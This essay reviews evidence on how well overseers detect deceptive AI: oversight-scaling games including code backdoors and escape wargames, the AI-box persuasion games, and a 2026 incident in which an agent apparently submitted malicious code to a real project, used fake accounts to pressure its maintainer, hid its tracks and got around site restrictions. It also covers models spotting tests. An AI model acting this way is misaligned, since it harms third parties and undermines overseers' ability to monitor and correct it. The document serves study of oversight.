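Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because these detectors look for statements that the model believes to be false. An AI that reports only the three best results out of ten can mislead while believing every statement it makes. Detecting an intention to mislead might still be possible, but Smith and colleagues explain why reliable examples of that are even harder to get than examples of known falsehoods.

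### How fast detection falls

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the capability gap itself the thing to vary. They had models of different abilities play four games, each with a deceiver and an overseer, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If the deceiver's rating is d points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

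| Deceiver's lead in the game's ratings | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

Each model also has a general rating, from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead in that rating need not mean a 400-point lead in a particular game. Suppose the deceiver and the overseer are evenly matched when their general ratings are equal, and the deceiver's rating then rises by 400 points while the overseer's stays the same. If each general point adds a full point of skill at deceiving, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. If it adds half a point, the chance falls to 24 percent, and if skill at deceiving has levelled off, the chance stays at 50 percent.

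| Game | What the deceiver must do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned answer | The judge; debaters hardly gain | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers who don't know who it is | The villagers, though both gain | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | The deceiver, though both gain | 10.0% |
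| Wargames | Escape from a company's control in a story that another AI narrates | The overseer; the deceiver hardly gains | 9.4% |

The estimates in the last column assume a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Oversight succeeds only if every step succeeds. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game.

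Debate looks much safer than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At 51.7 percent, the judge does barely better than guessing. The low figure for Wargames probably isn't due to better deception, since more capable deceivers hardly did better. The rules and the narrator seem to favor escape, and the narrator's ruling that a trick fooled a fictional scientist is poor evidence that it would fool a real one.

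The Backdoor Code result is the most informative about deception. More capable models won more often because they were better at writing a hidden flaw that worked. Among flaws that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. In Mafia, where players have little to go on except one another's words and votes, general ability did improve deception, but it improved detection more.

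All four estimates extend the trends beyond the data. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their general ratings span only 274 points. The estimates also assume that skill keeps rising with general ability. Engels and colleagues saw skill stop rising in a simple counting game, where two players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. Once a model had found the winning strategy, greater general ability gave it no further advantage.

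Detection therefore seems to get harder as the deceiver improves, at least in Mafia and Backdoor Code, but the rate varies by task. A better deceiver can't make people much less accurate when they have only its words to judge by, because players of the detective game already barely beat chance against GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A judge with an honest critic and something definite to check can cope with a much wider gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight, but a critic made it considerably better at judging solutions from a model that could solve five in eight.

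For detectors that use internal activity, the trend even favored the overseer when the models were lying on instruction. Nobody yet knows whether the same is true of lies learned in training, because Cooney and colleagues tested such lies only in two closely related models of the same size.

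## Role-played contests and real incidents

The experiments so far compared an AI with something else, such as a human persuader or an honest copy of the same model. Evidence from a series of games in which a person plays the AI, and from real incidents, has no such comparison. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

### The AI-box games

*That Alien Message* leaves out what the humans said to get their internet connection. Six years earlier, Yudkowsky had tried to show that such a conversation could succeed. People kept telling him that the makers of a dangerous AI could seal it in a computer, talk to it only by text and refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, could decide beforehand to refuse whatever he said. If the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end,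 Yudkowsky would pay $10.

He won that game in March 2002 and another in July with $20 at stake. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He first made sure they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped, with three wins in five games overall.

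Other people have since played the AI, with mixed results. Forum posts that link to the essay include *I attempted the AI Box Experiment (and lost)*, from 2013, and *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, from 2015. Players choose whether to report their games, so counting such posts wouldn't give a reliable success rate.

After the second game, Yudkowsky published suggested rules. The AI player may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, and neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. The rules also exclude most of the ways a careful listener could guard against deception.

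| Tool | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Waiting | The AI player can announce that a week has passed and carry on |
| Consulting others | The gatekeeper can't talk to real friends, only ask the AI to answer advice from imaginary ones |
| Checking evidence | The AI player decides what every test shows |
| Refusing | The gatekeeper can refuse throughout, for any reason or none |

The players in the first two games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length, so these restrictions may not have applied to them.

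Waiting, consulting and checking normally help because they bring in facts that the deceiver doesn't control, but the game has no such facts. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here's a cure", and within the game the cure is real. The gatekeeper can't catch lies about a world that the AI player is making up. The AI player therefore has an extreme information advantage, although both players have ordinary human intelligence. At most, the wins suggest that a persuader may not need superior intelligence when the listener can't check anything.

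Three of the gatekeepers let the AI out, though they could still have refused. A careful listener faces the same risk, because her policy protects her only while she sticks to it. One remedy is to require several people to agree before anything irreversible happens. Yudkowsky suggested a version of the game with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run it.

The games mostly test persuasion. The gatekeeper knows that the AI wants to get out, and the AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. Another version Yudkowsky suggested would come much closer to testing undetected deception, because it would count accepting such a gift as a win for the AI and have a third person read the chat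 to decide whether that had happened.

### What five games can show

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The five gatekeepers were far from a random sample. In 2002 he played only with people who favored keeping AIs in boxes and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. The later players seemed to him more curious than convinced. Even with a random sample, three wins in five games would be consistent with any true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent.

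Critics often say the gatekeepers had nothing real to lose, which is nearly true of the first two games. A gatekeeper who let the AI out gave up $10 or $20 and harmed nobody. The later gatekeepers had thousands of dollars at stake, and two of the three kept the AI in. This might mean that people resist better when they have more money to lose, but if the stakes made no difference, there would still be a 30 percent chance that the AI's three wins would include both low-stakes games.

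Secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read a winning argument and say it wouldn't have worked on them. But it also means nobody else can tell whether he won by making a good argument, wearing the gatekeeper down or appealing to their interest in AI risk. He has said only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

Hal Finney, one of his readers, proposed an improvement that would still have kept the winning conversation secret. Before the game, other people would question the gatekeeper in public and offer reasons to refuse. If the gatekeeper then changed their mind, outsiders would at least know how firm their resolve had been.

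### Fake accounts and a sceptical maintainer

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people who had not agreed to take part in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what Mythos 5 did when it got stuck.

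The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

| Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
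| The project's maintainer | The malicious code | Refused to accept it |
| A member of the public | Code that looked suspicious | Opened it in an isolated environment |
| AISI's security team | Unusual data transfers on July 28 | Raised the alarm |
| AISI's investigators | Records of all 122 test runs | Found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs |

The maintainer's judgment stopped the attack on the project, but AISI found out separately. The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reading the agent's activity and found the malicious code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation, and acknowledges that such monitoring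 could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

The agent had been using the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and this set off an alarm elsewhere. An agent can be very good at reasoning and still not know what its overseers are watching.

Seeking a second opinion is one of the careful listener's tools, but the fake accounts meant that a maintainer who looked to other users for one would have been hearing from the same AI. The maintainer could still examine the code, though, and turning down a change from a stranger usually does little harm. Those are good conditions for a listener, much better than those of a manager who can't check her AI's advice and has to make a decision by Friday.

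A maintainer who refuses protects only their own project. Even if every maintainer were very likely to refuse, an agent that approached hundreds of them would probably find one who accepted. Each extra attempt would also give someone another chance to warn others, but the warning might come too late for the project whose maintainer accepted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". (The tenth such run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.) The incident shows that a current model can try to deceive strangers without being told to, and that ordinary caution can stop it. It can't show how often such attempts succeed, and AISI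 thinks the margin was narrow in several instances.

### An honest answer that doesn't help

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that bears on whether AISI could have caught the agent by asking it what it was doing. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue on a simulated internet, so that it couldn't affect anyone.

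Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually recognized after about four additions that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

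A supervisor who questioned the model would therefore often have heard a correct answer and might have concluded that the project was safe. Even if the answer was honest, it didn't predict what the model would do, which is a problem for anyone who supervises an AI mainly by talking to it.

The agent's written reasoning could also have misled a supervisor. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise, for reasons that didn't support this. The most common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers have. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning got tasks done.

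It also makes it less clear whether the model was deceiving anyone. The fake accounts could have given the maintainer false beliefs, which is enough for deception under the behavioral definitions. But if the model really represented the maintainer as part of a simulation, it may not have been trying to mislead a real person.

An overseer may find this harder to deal with than a plain lie. Lie detectors look for statements the model believes are false, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning looks for signs of bad intent. If the model has already reasoned its way to a harmless explanation, its reasoning may show neither. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason. They also point out that written reasoning is hard to verify because it comes from the model under investigation, though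 they could hardly have understood the incident without it.

### When the AI recognizes the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the July incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, and Anthropic's newer models in no more than 1 percent.

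Researchers can't yet tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at detecting tests. In only 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5's output mentioned that its conduct might be under test, while output from the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

A tester, like the police interviewer who holds back a witness statement, depends on knowing something the subject doesn't, in this case that the situation is a test. Thinking harder doesn't reveal a fact that leaves no trace, but a simulated internet contains many signs that it is fake. A more capable model can notice more of them, which directly reduces the tester's advantage in information. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

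Testers should be able to get past some of this concealment by using records of real work instead of inventing a world, or by watching the model on real tasks where its actions can't do damage. Models also mistake real situations for tests. The July agent was on the real internet when it treated its target as simulated, so an AI that suspects a test may be wrong and may misbehave anyway.

### Searching the records afterwards

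Some incidents came to light long after they happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them. These cases involved unauthorized access rather than deception, but they show how well a company can find misconduct in its own records.

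Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Finding an incident seven months later is far too late to count as detection in the sense used here.

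The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that it works, because a search with a 50 percent chance of finding any given incident would find all four only 6 percent of the time. But people had already found those four incidents, and the search could still miss an AI that had kept its actions out of the transcript or made them look routine. Having one Claude model review the work of others also raises the earlier worry about using an AI to check itself.

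AISI also scanned around 40,000 of its own old transcripts for similar behavior that nobody had noticed at the time, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### An outside review of one company's assurances

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument that the company's models pose little risk by claiming that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably aren't good enough at acting unnoticed. The report lists as limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

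METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

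The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. Since those conclusions were unflattering, the veto is probably not a strong reason to doubt them. If METR is right, today's reassurance depends on the large capability gap, the first premise of the original argument, not existing yet. The reassurance will weaken as models improve unless the methods of checking improve too.

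Passing a test can be much less informative than failing one, which is one reason to be cautious about good results. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model would deceive its users in serious ways, and a test catches half of such models while wrongly failing 5 percent of honest ones. A model that fails then has about a 71 percent chance of being deceptive, while one that passes still has about a 12 percent chance. If deceptive models learn to recognize the test, so that it catches only one in five of them, a model that passes has about a 17 percent chance of being deceptive.

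When a new version of a model scores better on a deception test than the last one, the developers can't tell from the score alone whether they removed the deception or taught the model to pass. To find out, they would need a test that wasn't used in training and that the model doesn't recognize as a test.

### What gave them away

The July agent failed because a maintainer refused its code, and its overseers learned what it was doing from network traffic. Investigators found the rest in the records. The decisive evidence mostly came from outside the conversation, as it does when people lie to each other. No known case was decided by an expert questioner seeing through the AI's answers.

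The agent didn't control any of these sources of evidence (the maintainer's decision, the network monitor and the stored records), and that matters more than anyone's intelligence. If AISI had let it manage the security alerts, the same agent might have continued for much longer.

This record leaves out deceptions that nobody noticed, so it can't show what share of attempts people catch, though it does show where to look first. AISI is now building real-time monitoring for its evaluations that can block an action before it reaches anyone. That would have helped in July whether or not the maintainer was paying attention.
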